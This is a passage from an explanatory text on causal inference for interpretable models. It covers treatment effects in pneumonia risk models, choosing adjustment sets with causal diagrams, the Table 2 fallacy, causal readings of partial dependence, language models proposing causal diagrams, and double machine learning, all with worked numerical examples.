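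The asthma term in the model looks the same under both explanations, but they lead to different decisions. Sending asthma patients home would be dangerous if they survived because of intensive care, but many of them could safely stay at home if the reason was that their pneumonia was mild.

### Signs of treatment in other curves

The 2015 model also predicted a lower risk of death for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care. The 1990s team had readable models but had not recognised either problem.

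Lengerich and colleagues measured all three patterns in the same pneumonia data. After accounting for the other features, they found that the odds of death were more than 30% lower with chest pain, 20% lower with asthma and 18% lower with chronic lung disease. The reduction for chest pain may have a different explanation from the others. Lengerich and colleagues describe the feature as a history of chest pain and group it with chronic conditions, but Cooper and colleagues list it as pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that is often a symptom of the pneumonia itself. This pain might send people to a doctor sooner.

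Treatment can also change the shape of the curve that relates a blood test result to the risk of death. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Suppose that without treatment, the risk of death starts at zero and rises by 4 percentage points with each mg/dL of creatinine. Treatment brings anyone's risk to 10%, and doctors treat everyone above 5 mg/dL. The observed risk then rises to 20% just below the threshold and falls abruptly to 10% above it. Treatment would also reduce the risk for patients between 2.5 and 5, who don't receive it. If doctors instead treat a growing share of patients, from none at 3 to all at 6, the risk peaks at about 14% a little above 4 and then declines gradually.

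Lengerich and colleagues built tests for both shapes. To test for a jump, they replace it with a short sloping line and calculate how much worse the curve then fits the recorded deaths:

T = log-likelihood(original curve) − log-likelihood(smoothed curve)

To test for a reversal, they look for points where the slope of the curve changes sign. They count only peaks, because a dip usually marks the healthy range of a measurement. They also refit the model on 100 resampled datasets to see how stable the shape of each curve is.

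In the pneumonia data, the predicted risk was lower for patients with creatinine above 5, although such levels indicate advanced kidney disease. The researchers then examined intensive-care patients in three versions of the MIMIC database, all from one hospital, with 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospitalisations. In all three, the risk rose as blood sodium went above the healthy range of 135 to 145 mEq/L but fell at 150, and patients above 155 had a lower risk than those at 145. In the newest version, the risk was highest for creatinine between 3 and 5 and much lower above 5.

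The newest version also records treatments. Patients received more water and electrolytes starting at about the sodium level where the risk began to fall. The use of continuous renal replacement therapy, a form of dialysis, rose sharply at a creatinine level of 3 and again at 6. Lengerich and colleagues suggest that these treatments lower the risk, and that giving dialysis to more patients with moderately high creatinine might save lives.

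The timing supports the researchers' explanation for sodium better than for creatinine. Dialysis also became more common at a creatinine of 3, where the highest risks begin. The patients may differ too, since someone on long-term dialysis can have a creatinine of 8 on an ordinary day, while a reading of 4 may mean that previously healthy kidneys have just failed. Regression discontinuity designs can give a fairer estimate by comparing patients just above and just below a strict threshold, but the researchers' tests only detect the shape of a curve. They say that establishing a causal link will require prospective studies. Their method can find places where treatment may be distorting a model, but these still need a separate causal analysis.

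### Editing the term

A team that finds a misleading term can edit the model. Caruana and colleagues propose either deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes a team that worked with the same data and removed the effect of asthma, using software for editing additive models. A researcher made the edit on a video call with a physician and two colleagues. The team called it conservative, since asthma patients might be at higher risk than average, and noted that further experiments were needed.

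In the invented hospital, deleting the asthma term gives every patient a predicted risk of 11.2%. For asthma patients, this is closer to the 25% risk they would face under ordinary care, but still less than half of it. To reach 25%, an expert would have to set the term to about +0.97 on the log-odds scale, a number the expert can't get from the model or from records that don't include treatment. Such an edit puts a belief into the model, which may well be better than the original term but isn't an estimate of the effect of asthma or of treatment.

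Testing the edited model on more patients from the same hospital won't show whether the edit is right. Under the hospital's current practice, 7.9% of asthma patients die, so the original prediction looks accurate and the edited one looks too high. A prediction of 25%, the correct risk under ordinary care, would look the least accurate.

Removing the asthma feature and retraining can bring the problem back. Asthma patients often wheeze, and wheezing is another of the 46 features, so a retrained model could assign wheezing some of the reduction in predicted risk that it used to assign to asthma. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests instead adding a feature highly correlated with asthma and retraining, after which the asthma term would probably show an increased risk. This can work if the new feature records the care that patients received. But if doctors also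 send sicker patients to intensive care, the new asthma term can be wrong in either direction.

People can also disagree about whether a term needs editing. The researchers who developed the editing software asked seven data scientists to try it on a model that predicts whether people will repay loans. For applicants with almost no debt, the predicted chance of repayment rose as debt increased. Five participants thought this made sense, because people without debts may have little experience of borrowing. Two of the five flattened the curve anyway, and one explained that a model shouldn't punish people for having no debt. That edit reflects a judgement about fairness, but someone who later reads the flat curve could easily mistake it for a finding about borrowers. One participant worried that the software would let people "just add whatever relationship they want".

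Readability let the 1990s team find a dangerous pattern before the model affected any patients, and it gave them a reason to distrust models they couldn't inspect. But they noticed the asthma rule because it contradicted what doctors already believed. Suppose the invented hospital had sent half of its asthma patients to intensive care instead of 90%. Then 15.5% of the asthma patients would have died, compared with 11.2% of the other patients. The model would show asthma raising the risk, as doctors expect, and probably nobody would question it. Its estimate of an asthma patient's risk under ordinary care would still be too low by nearly ten percentage points.

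## Asking the causal question and choosing what to adjust for

A doctor may have to choose between intensive care and an ordinary ward for a pneumonia patient with asthma. An analyst who wants to help has to start from that choice, and only then look for data and a model relevant to it.

### Describing the trial one would run

A complete causal question specifies an intervention, a comparison, a population, an outcome and a time. "Does intensive care help?" specifies only the intervention. Researchers often fill in the rest by describing the randomised trial that would answer the question, called the target trial, and then working out how to imitate it with existing records. *Target Trial Emulation in Observational Research* credits Hernán and Robins with codifying these two steps. According to *Best (but oft forgotten) practices*, a guide for nutrition researchers, researchers settle these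 details before enrolling anyone in a real trial, but seem to give them less thought when they use observational data.

For the pneumonia question, the trial and its imitation might look like this:

| | Target trial | Hospital records |
|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible | Adults with asthma admitted with pneumonia | The same |
| Treatments | Intensive care or an ordinary ward, from admission | The first place the patient was sent |
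| Assignment | A coin toss | The doctors' judgement |
| Outcome | Death from any cause | The same |
| Follow-up | From admission to day 30 | The same |
| Comparison | Difference in the risk of death | The same, after adjustment |

*Improving the design of observational studies in orthopaedics* recommends a side-by-side layout of this kind. These rows define the quantity to estimate, and the analyst's later choice of statistical method doesn't change it. The trial should use only variables in the records, but *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* notes that describing a trial the data can't support still helps readers see what is missing.

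Getting the follow-up row wrong can make a treatment appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose intensive care makes no difference to survival. Of 1,000 patients, 100 die in ordinary wards on the first day. The next day the hospital moves half of the 900 survivors to intensive care, and a tenth of each half later dies. An analyst who sorts patients by whether they ever reached intensive care finds that 45 of 450 died there (10%), compared with 145 of the other 550 (26%). Patients had to survive the first day to be moved, so all the early deaths are counted in the ordinary-ward group. This couldn't happen in a randomized trial that started follow-up when patients were assigned to treatment.

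Random assignment is harder to imitate. Doctors chose where each patient went, and they probably sent sicker patients to intensive care. The analyst has to adjust for variables to compensate for the lack of randomization, and choosing those variables requires a causal diagram.

### From a diagram to an adjustment set

To draw the diagram, the analyst asks people who know the subject what influenced the treatment and what influences the outcome. The analyst also includes any common cause of two variables already in the diagram, even if nobody recorded it. An arrow from one variable to another allows for an effect of any size. Leaving the arrow out is a stronger claim, because it means there is no direct effect.

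The diagram then determines which sets of variables are enough. Pearl's back-door criterion is the usual test. A path is any sequence of arrows that connects two variables, whichever way the arrows point, and a back-door path from X to Y is one that begins with an arrow into X. A set Z is a valid adjustment set for the effect of X on Y if

- Z contains no effect of X, direct or indirect, and
- Z blocks every back-door path from X to Y.

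Z blocks a path if Z contains a variable on the path that isn't a collider there, or if the path has a collider and Z contains neither that collider nor anything it affects.

Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, give an abstract diagram that shows why the rule about colliders matters. We can apply it to a drug's effect on strokes. Doctors prescribe the drug for high blood pressure, which also causes strokes. People who live near a clinic are more likely to get the drug, and they have lower blood pressure because of earlier care. Kidney disease raises both blood pressure and the risk of a stroke.

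drug ← blood pressure → stroke

drug ← nearby clinic → blood pressure ← kidney disease → stroke

Adjusting for blood pressure before treatment blocks the upper path but opens the lower one, where blood pressure is a collider. Among people with the same blood pressure, those near a clinic are more likely to have kidney disease, since something must be offsetting the effect of their better care on blood pressure. They are also more likely to get the drug, so the drug becomes associated with kidney disease and looks more dangerous than it is. Also adjusting for either distance from a clinic or kidney disease closes the lower path again. An analyst with no data on kidney disease can therefore get the right answer by adjusting for blood pressure and how far people live from a clinic.

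Once someone has drawn the causal diagram, finding a valid adjustment set is routine. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026), which tests language models on such problems, acknowledges that an ordinary graph algorithm can solve them directly.

### The adjustment formula

If Z is a valid adjustment set, the average outcome under an intervention is

E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ_z E[Y | X = x, Z = z] × P(Z = z)

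The formula takes the average outcome among people with X = x in each group z and weights it by that group's share of the whole population.

In the invented hospital of the previous section, the patients sent to intensive care were no sicker than the rest. Suppose that at another hospital they are sicker, and that severity is the only common cause of care and death among asthma patients:

| | Share of patients | Sent to intensive care | Risk in ordinary ward | Risk in intensive care |
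|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild pneumonia | 50% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Severe pneumonia | 50% | 80% | 40% | 20% |

Of the patients in intensive care, 80% have severe pneumonia, so 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 17% of them die. In the ordinary wards, 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16% die. Intensive care looks slightly harmful, although it halves the risk for everyone. The adjustment formula gives both kinds of care the same mix of patients:

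Intensive care: 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5% = 12.5%

Ordinary ward: 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%

The effect is a reduction of 12.5 percentage points. The unadjusted comparison is wrong because it weights each group by P(Z = z | X = x), the group's share of the people who received treatment x.

### Adjusting for something the treatment changed

The back-door criterion excludes adjustment for variables that come after the treatment, even in a perfectly randomised trial. Many analysts still adjust for everything they have recorded because they believe more control is safer.

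Suppose a coin toss decides who gets one dose of a drug, X. The dose lowers the patient's fever on day three by one degree. Hidden hardiness, R, also lowers fever, and it shortens the hospital stay directly as well. With everything measured from its average,

fever = −X − R

stay = fever − R + noise

Substituting for fever gives stay = −X − 2R + noise. The coin toss makes the dose unrelated to R, so regressing the stay on the dose gives the correct coefficient of −1, meaning that each dose shortens the stay by a day. Adding fever to the regression changes the coefficient on the dose to +1, because R = −X − fever and so the stay equals X + 2 × fever + noise.

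The drug acts only by lowering fever, so its direct effect is zero. If holding fever fixed only removed the mediated effect, the drug's coefficient would also be zero, as in the earlier chain from X through M to Y. But fever is also a collider, because the drug and hardiness both affect it. Among patients with the same fever on day three, those who received the drug are less hardy, since they needed it to reach that fever, and this difference makes a helpful drug seem harmful when the model includes fever.

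### HIV, smoking, age and stroke

A regression with a valid adjustment set gives a causal answer for the feature the analyst chose the set for, but not necessarily for the others. Medical papers often describe their participants in Table 1 and list regression coefficients in Table 2, which can lead readers to interpret every row the same way. Westreich and Greenland (2013) named this mistake in *The Table 2 Fallacy*.

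Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of a stroke over the next ten years. In their diagram, age affects smoking, age and smoking both affect the chance of HIV infection, and all three affect the risk of stroke. The regression is

log-odds of stroke = β₀ + β₁ HIV + β₂ smoking + β₃ age

Adjusting for smoking and age blocks every back-door path from HIV to stroke, so β₁ is the total effect of HIV on the log-odds of stroke at any given age and level of smoking. The coefficient on smoking, β₂, is a direct effect that excludes any effect smoking has through HIV, because the regression holds HIV fixed. The coefficient on age is also a direct effect, but it excludes the effects of age through both smoking and HIV.

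Westreich and Greenland then add a hidden variable U that affects both smoking and stroke. The HIV coefficient remains unconfounded, because U is connected to HIV only through smoking, which the regression holds fixed. But U now confounds the smoking coefficient. The age coefficient is also biased, because the regression adjusts for smoking, which is a collider between age and U. The analyst can't avoid this by dropping smoking from the regression, because estimating the effect of HIV requires adjusting for it.

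A made-up linear version puts numbers on the argument. Treat every variable as a continuous quantity measured from its average, and let Y be a score for the risk of stroke:

smoking = age + noise

HIV = 0.5 smoking + 0.5 age + noise

Y = 2 HIV + smoking + age + noise

One more unit of smoking adds 1 to Y directly and 0.5 × 2 = 1 through HIV, for a total of 2. One more unit of age adds 1 directly, 1 through HIV alone and 2 through smoking, for a total of 4. Now suppose the noise in the smoking equation is a hidden cause U, such as stress might be, that also adds 2U to Y. Since U = smoking − age, the regression becomes 2 HIV + 3 smoking − age.

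| | Total effect | Direct effect | Coefficient without U | Coefficient with U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Smoking | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Age | 4 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

When stress is the hidden cause, ageing seems to protect people from strokes. Among people who smoke the same amount, older people are under less stress because their age accounts for more of their smoking.

Analysts who want several total effects usually need several regressions. If there is no hidden cause, a regression on smoking and age, without HIV, gives the total effect of smoking, and a regression on age alone gives the total effect of age. With a hidden cause U, the regression on age alone still gives 4, but the regression on smoking and age gives smoking a coefficient of 4 instead of 2. *The Table 2 Fallacy*, a teaching page from the makers of the causal diagram tool DAGitty, concludes that readers can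 usually interpret at most one coefficient in a regression as a total effect. However, if no feature affects another and nothing is hidden, all the coefficients are total effects.

The same warning applies to additive models with terms for pairs of features. Suppose a pair term shows that HIV raises the risk of stroke more in smokers than in non-smokers. That difference can be real even if giving up smoking would not change the effect of HIV, because U, rather than smoking, might make smokers more vulnerable.

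### Three million births

In *Revisiting the Table 2 Fallacy*, Bandoli, Palmsten and colleagues (2018) examined how much this matters in real data, using 2,963,888 single births in California between 2007 and 2012. Their main regression estimated the effect of preeclampsia, a disorder of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure, on the risk of a preterm birth. It also included previous preterm birth, alcohol abuse, education and several characteristics of the mother. They then refitted the model separately for previous preterm birth, alcohol abuse and education, each time using their causal diagram to choose the adjustment set for that feature.

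In the diagram, a previous preterm birth raises the risk partly by making preeclampsia more likely. Removing preeclampsia from the regression should therefore strengthen the coefficient for previous preterm birth, and its risk ratio did rise by 10%, to a value outside the original confidence interval. The main regression had left out drug abuse, which the researchers treated as a common cause of alcohol abuse and preterm birth. When they removed preeclampsia and added drug abuse, the risk ratio for alcohol abuse was 23% lower than in the main regression. They expected little change for education, because it doesn't affect preeclampsia in their diagram, and its risk ratio changed by less than 1%.

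These changes are modest, and none reversed a conclusion. How to interpret them also depends on the diagram. If alcohol abuse leads people to abuse drugs, drug abuse is a mediator, and adjusting for it removed part of the effect that the researchers wanted to estimate. The risk ratio would fall whether drug abuse is a confounder or a mediator. Bandoli and colleagues describe their assumption that drug abuse affects preeclampsia only through alcohol abuse as particularly strong and perhaps unlikely. They add that earlier preeclampsia might have caused the previous preterm birth, which would also bias that estimate.

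### When a readable curve is an effect

The curves of an additive model have the same problem as the rows of Table 2, and a plot called partial dependence shows why. To compute it for one feature, the analyst sets that feature to x for everyone in the data, leaves their other features alone, and averages the predictions:

PD₁(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ g(x, other features of person i)

Here g is the model. Zhao and Hastie noticed that this is the back-door adjustment formula, with the model's prediction in place of E[Y | X = x, Z = z] and all the other features in place of Z. For an additive model that predicts a number, the calculation is short:

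(1/n) Σᵢ [b₀ + f₁(x) + f₂(xᵢ₂) + … + fₚ(xᵢₚ)] = f₁(x) + constant

Only f₁(x) depends on x, so the partial dependence equals the shape function up to a constant. Anyone who reads a shape function as a causal effect is therefore adjusting for every other feature in the model, whether or not they meant to.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the same holds on the scale of log-odds, but the curve doesn't translate directly into a change in the population's risk. Suppose half of the patients have a risk of 10% and half a risk of 50%, and a change in the feature adds 1 to everyone's log-odds. The risks become 23% and 73%, so the average rises from 30% to 48%. The log-odds of the average risk rise by only 0.77. Averaging the predicted probabilities gives the correct change in the population's risk.

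A shape function shows a feature's causal effect on the outcome only under several conditions. The most demanding is that all the other features together form a valid adjustment set for that feature. Zhao and Hastie illustrate this with data on house prices in 506 areas around Boston. They assume that air pollution doesn't affect any of the other features and that those features block all the back-door paths. If so, the partial dependence plots from three machine-learning methods estimate pollution's total effect on prices. In the plots, prices barely respond until nitrogen oxides reach about 0.67 parts per 10 million, and then drop. Zhao and Hastie say that the drop might be causal or might reflect remaining confounding. The assumption that pollution doesn't affect the other features is also open to question, because one of them describes the social class of residents, and dirty air may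 drive richer people away.

Distance from the city's employment centres is a feature in the same models, but it has to be read differently. Distance can affect crime and several other features, so holding those fixed leaves at most its direct effect on price. Prices rise with distance in the raw data, but the model's curve falls, which suggests that people would pay more to live near the centre if crime and everything else were equal. The falling curve would mislead a developer deciding where to build, because the developer can't choose a location separately from its crime level.

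Timing sometimes helps justify the choice of what to adjust for. Zhao and Hastie also examined how often people shared 39,797 news articles. Editors usually choose the title late in the process, so it can't have affected most other features of the article. The number of shares varied by up to 30% with the emotional tone of the title, but by no more than 10% after averaging over the other features. Timing doesn't rule out hidden common causes, though, such as a shocking event that could lead to both an emotional title and many shares.

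The model must also fit well. Molnar and colleagues simulated an outcome in which the effect of one feature depends on another. A linear model couldn't represent the true curves, while a random forest fitted the training data too closely and produced jagged curves. A support vector machine, which had a low error on new data, came closest to the true curves. To fit well, an additive model needs terms for any important pairs of features.

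Adjustment also requires overlap, which means that every kind of patient could have received each treatment. Suppose that the hospital in the adjustment example sent every severe case to intensive care. The formula requires the risk for severe cases in an ordinary ward, which is 40%, but the records would contain no such patients. An additive model of risk would still produce an estimate by applying the 5-point benefit of intensive care in mild cases to severe ones. It would predict a 25% risk for severe cases in an ordinary ward. The estimated average benefit would then be 5 points instead of 12.5, and nothing in the plot would look odd.

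Finally, the intervention has to be well defined. A doctor can give one more dose but can't simply assign "no asthma", and it's unclear what it would mean to change a patient's age. Even lowering pollution is ambiguous, because closing a factory and restricting traffic might lower it by the same amount but have different effects on house prices. Westreich and Greenland point out that the direct effect of age in their example involves holding people's smoking constant as they grow older, which would be unethical for smokers.

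An analyst has to make this case separately for each feature. Caruana's pneumonia model had 46 features, so interpreting all its curves as causal effects would take 46 arguments, each with a different adjustment set. Several of these arguments would fail because the model included both chronic diseases and the test results those diseases change.

### Causal dependence plots

When one feature affects another, a person may want to know how the prediction responds if both change together. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen developed a plot for this in *Causal Dependence Plots*. The user supplies a causal diagram of the features, with equations for the arrows. For each person in the data, the software sets the chosen feature to a new value, uses the equations to calculate how that person's other features would change, and runs the model on the revised record. The average of these predictions is the total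 dependence. Resetting the other features to their original values before making the prediction gives the direct dependence.

In their main example, parents' income P affects a school's funding F, and both affect graduates' starting salary S:

F = 2P³ + noise

S = F − P² + noise

If income rises from 1 to 1.5, the salary falls by 1.25 when funding stays the same but rises by 3.5 when funding responds according to the equation. A plot that shows only one of these changes would mislead anyone who needed the other.

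Loftus and colleagues prove that partial dependence always equals direct dependence in this sense. Zhao and Hastie instead read it as a total effect, but the two readings agree when the feature affects no other feature, since nothing else then needs to change. In data on proteins in human cells, predictions of one protein's level rose with the level of the enzyme PKA when the other proteins responded to it, but fell when the software held them fixed.

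The theorem concerns a model's prediction, so it holds for any model. In the income example, a random forest's direct dependence on income sloped upwards, although the true direct effect on salary is negative. The stroke example shows the same gap in a readable model. With the cause U hidden, the regression is 2 HIV + 3 smoking − age. Raising smoking by one unit raises HIV by 0.5, so the prediction's total dependence on smoking is 3 + 2 × 0.5 = 4. The total effect of smoking on the outcome is only 2, because the coefficients are confounded even when the diagram of the recorded features is correct.

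The plots also require knowledge that most analysts lack, since the user has to supply equations as well as arrows. Loftus and colleagues suggest plotting the results for several candidate diagrams and showing the range, which at least lets readers see whether the direction of the curve depends on an uncertain arrow.

### Where the diagram comes from

Every method in this section relies on the diagram, and researchers often say little about how they drew theirs. *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals* (Deng and Du, 2026) reviewed 72 diagrams from studies in four leading journals. The studies' researchers didn't say what evidence supported the arrows in 50 of the diagrams, and they reported consulting experts for only 11. In 39 cases, they adjusted for different variables than the diagram required. Some lacked data on a confounder, while others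 added variables that weren't confounders or weren't in the diagram. The review didn't examine how much these discrepancies changed the results.

Medical researchers have begun to use language models to draw causal diagrams, which the models can do in seconds. *Causal insights into gestational diabetes mellitus* describes a study in which researchers gave GPT-4 only the variables' names, asked it which variables cause which, and then combined its answers with clinical expertise and published research.

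Tests of such diagrams are easy to get wrong. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, found that models had memorised some standard test diagrams. A model could reproduce all the arrows in one called Asia from just its name and a list of its variables. Accuracy was measured with an F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect diagram and falls with missing or false arrows. A method that used a language model scored 0.93 on Asia but 0.54 on a newer diagram of Alzheimer's disease. Using the model's answers as a starting point for the PC algorithm, which tests the data for independence, raised the score on the Alzheimer's diagram to 0.67.

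These tests used models from around the time of GPT-4, so the scores don't show what the models of late 2026 can do. The Alzheimer's diagram used as the target was also uncertain, because the five experts who drew it disagreed substantially. The final version kept any arrow that at least two of them supported, so a model could lose points for leaving out an arrow that three of the experts had also left out.

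More recent work finds that language models tend to include too many arrows. In *Causal Modeling of Adverse Pregnancy Outcomes via Adaptive LLM Proposals* (2026), their diagrams contained more of the true arrows than diagrams inferred from data alone, but also more false ones. Pruning the diagrams with data removed some false arrows along with weak but real ones, and more than doubled the number of wrong causal conclusions on the pregnancy data. A method that used repeated proposals from the language model did best. Some errors are more harmful than others when choosing an adjustment set. A false arrow that makes a harmless variable look like a confounder usually just adds an unnecessary variable, but a reversed arrow can make a mediator look like a confounder.

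One way to catch such errors is to have a second language model check the first one's work. *Can LLMs Assist Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Causal Modeling?* (2025) used this method to check proposed causal arrows. This check was useful for identifying confounders missing from the dataset. But some of the proposed arrows ran in both directions, which a causal diagram doesn't allow, so the researchers had to choose a direction themselves. Splitting a variable by time often helps with this problem. For example, illness on Monday affects the dose on Tuesday, which affects illness on Wednesday. The researchers also took agreement between the language models as grounds for confidence, but this is weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts, because the models may have learned the same mistake from the same texts.

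*Expert-Guided g-computation with Large Language Models for Estimating Causal Effects on Timings* (2026) breaks the task into five steps and prompts a language model to look for confounders by working backwards from the treatment. *CausalGuard* (2026) has a language model propose several diagrams, discards those that conflict with the data, and averages the estimates from the rest. Its statistical guarantee covers this average, which equals the true effect only under further conditions. Averaging doesn't help if all the proposed diagrams omit the same hidden cause.

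Language models are good at suggesting variables an analyst has forgotten. In *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026), four models suggested unmeasured confounders for published studies. For a study of smoking and lung scarring, all four suggested workplace exposure to dust and similar hazards, a plausible common cause that the original study hadn't measured.

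A proposed diagram needs to be justified, whether it came from a colleague or a capable language model. The data can't always justify it, as in the example of the three worlds, and the deciding facts are often local. A language model has probably read that hospitals send asthma patients with pneumonia to intensive care, but it can't know whether this hospital did so in the years the records cover, so someone has to ask the staff. The analyst should then be able to give a reason for including or omitting each arrow that affects the adjustment set. Where experts disagree about an arrow, the analyst can work out the adjustment set both ways and see whether the estimate changes.

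## Estimating an effect when the common causes are measured

After choosing an adjustment set and measuring every variable in it, an analyst still has to estimate the effect. Ordinary regression is enough when there are few variables and their effects are linear, as in scikit-learn's simulated wage data. When there are hundreds of confounders, or their effects are nonlinear in unknown ways, analysts often use machine learning. The resulting model can predict very well but still give the wrong effect, even though no confounder is missing.

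### How an accurate model misplaces credit

The usual cause is regularisation, the penalty on large weights that can make a model keep one proxy and drop another. Suppose a company advertises most to customers who use its product heavily. Heavy users renew their subscriptions more often, but the advertising does nothing. Let X be usage, D ad spending and Y a score for renewal:

Y = X + noise

D = X + V

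V is random variation in the ad budget, with variance 0.1. X and the noise each have variance 1. The best weights for predicting Y are 1 on usage and 0 on ad spending. Ridge regression with a penalty of 0.1 instead picks the weights a (on usage) and b (on ad spending) that minimise

(1 − a − b)² + 0.1b² + 0.1(a² + b²)

The first two terms are the extra prediction error and the last is the penalty. The minimum is at a = 0.625 and b = 0.3125. Usage and ad spending are strongly correlated, so ridge splits the weight between them, as it does with identical features. The prediction error rises only from 1 to 1.014, but the weight on ad spending is now 0.31 instead of zero. Exempting ad spending from the penalty makes the estimate worse, raising its weight to 0.48, because the penalty still shrinks the weight on usage and the weight on ad spending grows to compensate.

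Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, found a similar bias with a random forest. They used the forest to learn how the confounders affect the outcome, subtracted its predictions from the outcome, and regressed the remainder on the feature. The estimates clustered well above the true value, even though the confounders' effect was a smooth function of a few variables, which should suit a forest.

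### Double machine learning

Their remedy is to predict the feature as well as the outcome. Let X now stand for all the confounders, and suppose

Y = θD + g(X) + U

D = m(X) + V

where θ is the effect of D, g and m are curves of any shape, and U and V average zero whatever the values of the confounders. The method has three steps:

1. Train a model to predict the feature D from the confounders, and subtract its predictions from D. Call what is left D̃.
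2. Train a model to predict the outcome Y from the same confounders, without D, and subtract its predictions from Y. Call what is left Ỹ.
3. Regress Ỹ on D̃. The slope is the estimated effect:

θ̂ = Σ D̃ᵢỸᵢ / Σ D̃ᵢ²

In the advertising example, D̃ is the ad spending that a customer's usage doesn't explain. If ads worked, customers who saw more of them than their usage predicts would also renew more than their usage predicts. Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* that when the first two steps use ordinary linear regression, the slope equals the coefficient on D from a single regression of Y on D and X. The method extends that calculation to models of any kind.

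It also tolerates mistakes in those models. If both predictions use ridge regression with a penalty of 0.1, each gives usage a weight of 0.91 instead of 1, so about 0.09X remains in D̃ and in Ỹ. The final slope is then 0.09² / (0.1 + 0.09²), or about 0.08, compared with 0.31 from the single ridge regression. Halving the penalty reduces the final slope from 0.08 to 0.02, but reduces the single regression's slope only from 0.31 to 0.24.

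The general formula shows why. If the two predictions miss by δ_D and δ_Y, which vary with the confounders, then D̃ = V + δ_D and Ỹ = θV + U + δ_Y. With plenty of data the slope is

(θ Var(V) + E[δ_D δ_Y]) / (Var(V) + E[δ_D²])

Terms with a single error drop out because U and V average zero at every value of X. Only products of two errors remain, and the product of two small errors is much smaller than either. In the approach that predicts only the outcome, a mistake correlated with D directly biases the estimate.

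The first-step models still have to be fairly accurate. Chance variation in the final estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of records, so the usual theory requires the error in each first-step model to shrink faster than n^(−1/4). With 10,000 records, 1/√n is 1/100 and n^(−1/4) is 1/10. Ahrens and colleagues warn that no known method can guarantee that the first-step errors shrink this fast when there are many confounders and their effects have no simplifying structure.

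### Splitting the sample

The cancellation also requires the first-step models' errors to be unrelated to the random variation in the records they are applied to. A flexible model partly memorises the records it is trained on, so its errors on those records are related to that variation. Suppose the outcome model reproduces half of each customer's random deviation and the feature model reproduces none. Every Ỹ is then half its proper size, so the estimated effect is θ/2 however many customers there are.

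Cross-fitting prevents this. The analyst divides the records at random into, say, five parts, trains both models on four of them, and calculates D̃ and Ỹ for the fifth. The analyst repeats this until each part has been held out once, then carries out step 3 on all the records.

The answer then depends slightly on the random division. Ahrens and colleagues reanalysed data on hospital admission and out-of-pocket medical spending. For one group of patients, five divisions gave estimates from 3,204 to 3,486 dollars, a range of about 30% of the standard error. They recommend repeating the procedure and reporting the median estimate.

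The choice of model can matter far more. In another reanalysis, they estimated how the pay offered for 258,352 online tasks affects the time it takes to fill them, adjusting for the tasks' descriptions. Twelve methods for the first two steps gave estimates from −3.9 to 2.1. The three versions of XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, accounted for about 85% of the variance in time and 74% of the variance in pay on tasks not used to fit them. Their estimates were between −0.04 and −0.06, which means that 10% more pay shortens the wait by about half a percent. The neural networks accounted for less than 4% of the variance in time, and their estimates were very unstable. Predictive accuracy doesn't validate an effect read from a single model, but poor accuracy in the first two steps is a good reason to distrust the effect estimated in the third.

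### Weighting and doubly robust estimation

When the feature is a yes-or-no treatment, another option is to weight each person by

1 / P(the treatment they received | X)

The second hospital in the previous section sent 20% of its 500 mild asthma cases and 80% of its 500 severe cases to intensive care. Five mild and 80 severe patients died in intensive care, so weighting gives 5/0.2 + 80/0.8 = 125 deaths per 1,000 patients, or 12.5%. In the ordinary wards, 40 mild and 40 severe patients died, so weighting gives 40/0.8 + 40/0.2 = 250 deaths per 1,000, or 25%. Both rates match the results of the adjustment formula.

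Doubly robust estimation starts from a model's predicted outcomes and uses the weights to correct them. Suppose a model ignores severity and predicts that 17% of patients would die in intensive care, or 170 per 1,000. Among the 100 mild patients treated there, 5 died instead of the predicted 17. Dividing the difference by their 0.2 probability of being treated there gives a correction of −12/0.2 = −60. Among the 400 severe patients, whose probability was 0.8, 80 died instead of 68, which adds 12/0.8 = 15. The corrected figure is 170 − 60 + 15 = 125, which is right despite the wrong model. A correct outcome model would likewise correct for wrong weights, but if both are wrong, the estimate generally is too.

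This formula has the error-cancelling property described above, so combining it with cross-fitting gives double machine learning for yes-or-no treatments. Ahrens and colleagues tested it on simulated outcomes for 9,915 real households, in which eligibility for a retirement savings plan raised financial assets by about $6,889. All the methods used random forests.

| Method | Average bias | 95% intervals containing the true effect |
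|---|---|---|
| Doubly robust, cross-fitted | 47 | 94.5% |
| Doubly robust, not cross-fitted | 142 | 91.1% |
| Outcome model alone, cross-fitted | 595 | 83.4% |
| Weighting alone, cross-fitted | 756 | 85.1% |

### Checking overlap

None of these methods can compare people who have no counterparts in the other treatment group. For a yes-or-no treatment, the standard check is to predict each person's probability of treatment, known as the propensity score, and plot its distribution separately for the treated and the untreated. Overlap fails where only one group appears, and it is weak where the probability is close to 0 or 1. If severely ill patients have a 1% chance of staying in an ordinary ward, inverse probability weighting gives each one who stays there a weight of 100, so a single patient's survival or death can substantially change the estimate.

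For a numerical feature such as ad spending, the analyst can check how much of its variance is left after step 1. In the example above, it was 0.1 out of 1.1, or 9%. If V had a variance of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the same first-step errors would give a slope of 0.45 instead of 0.08. A model that predicts the feature almost perfectly is therefore a problem, because it leaves almost no variation from which to estimate the effect.

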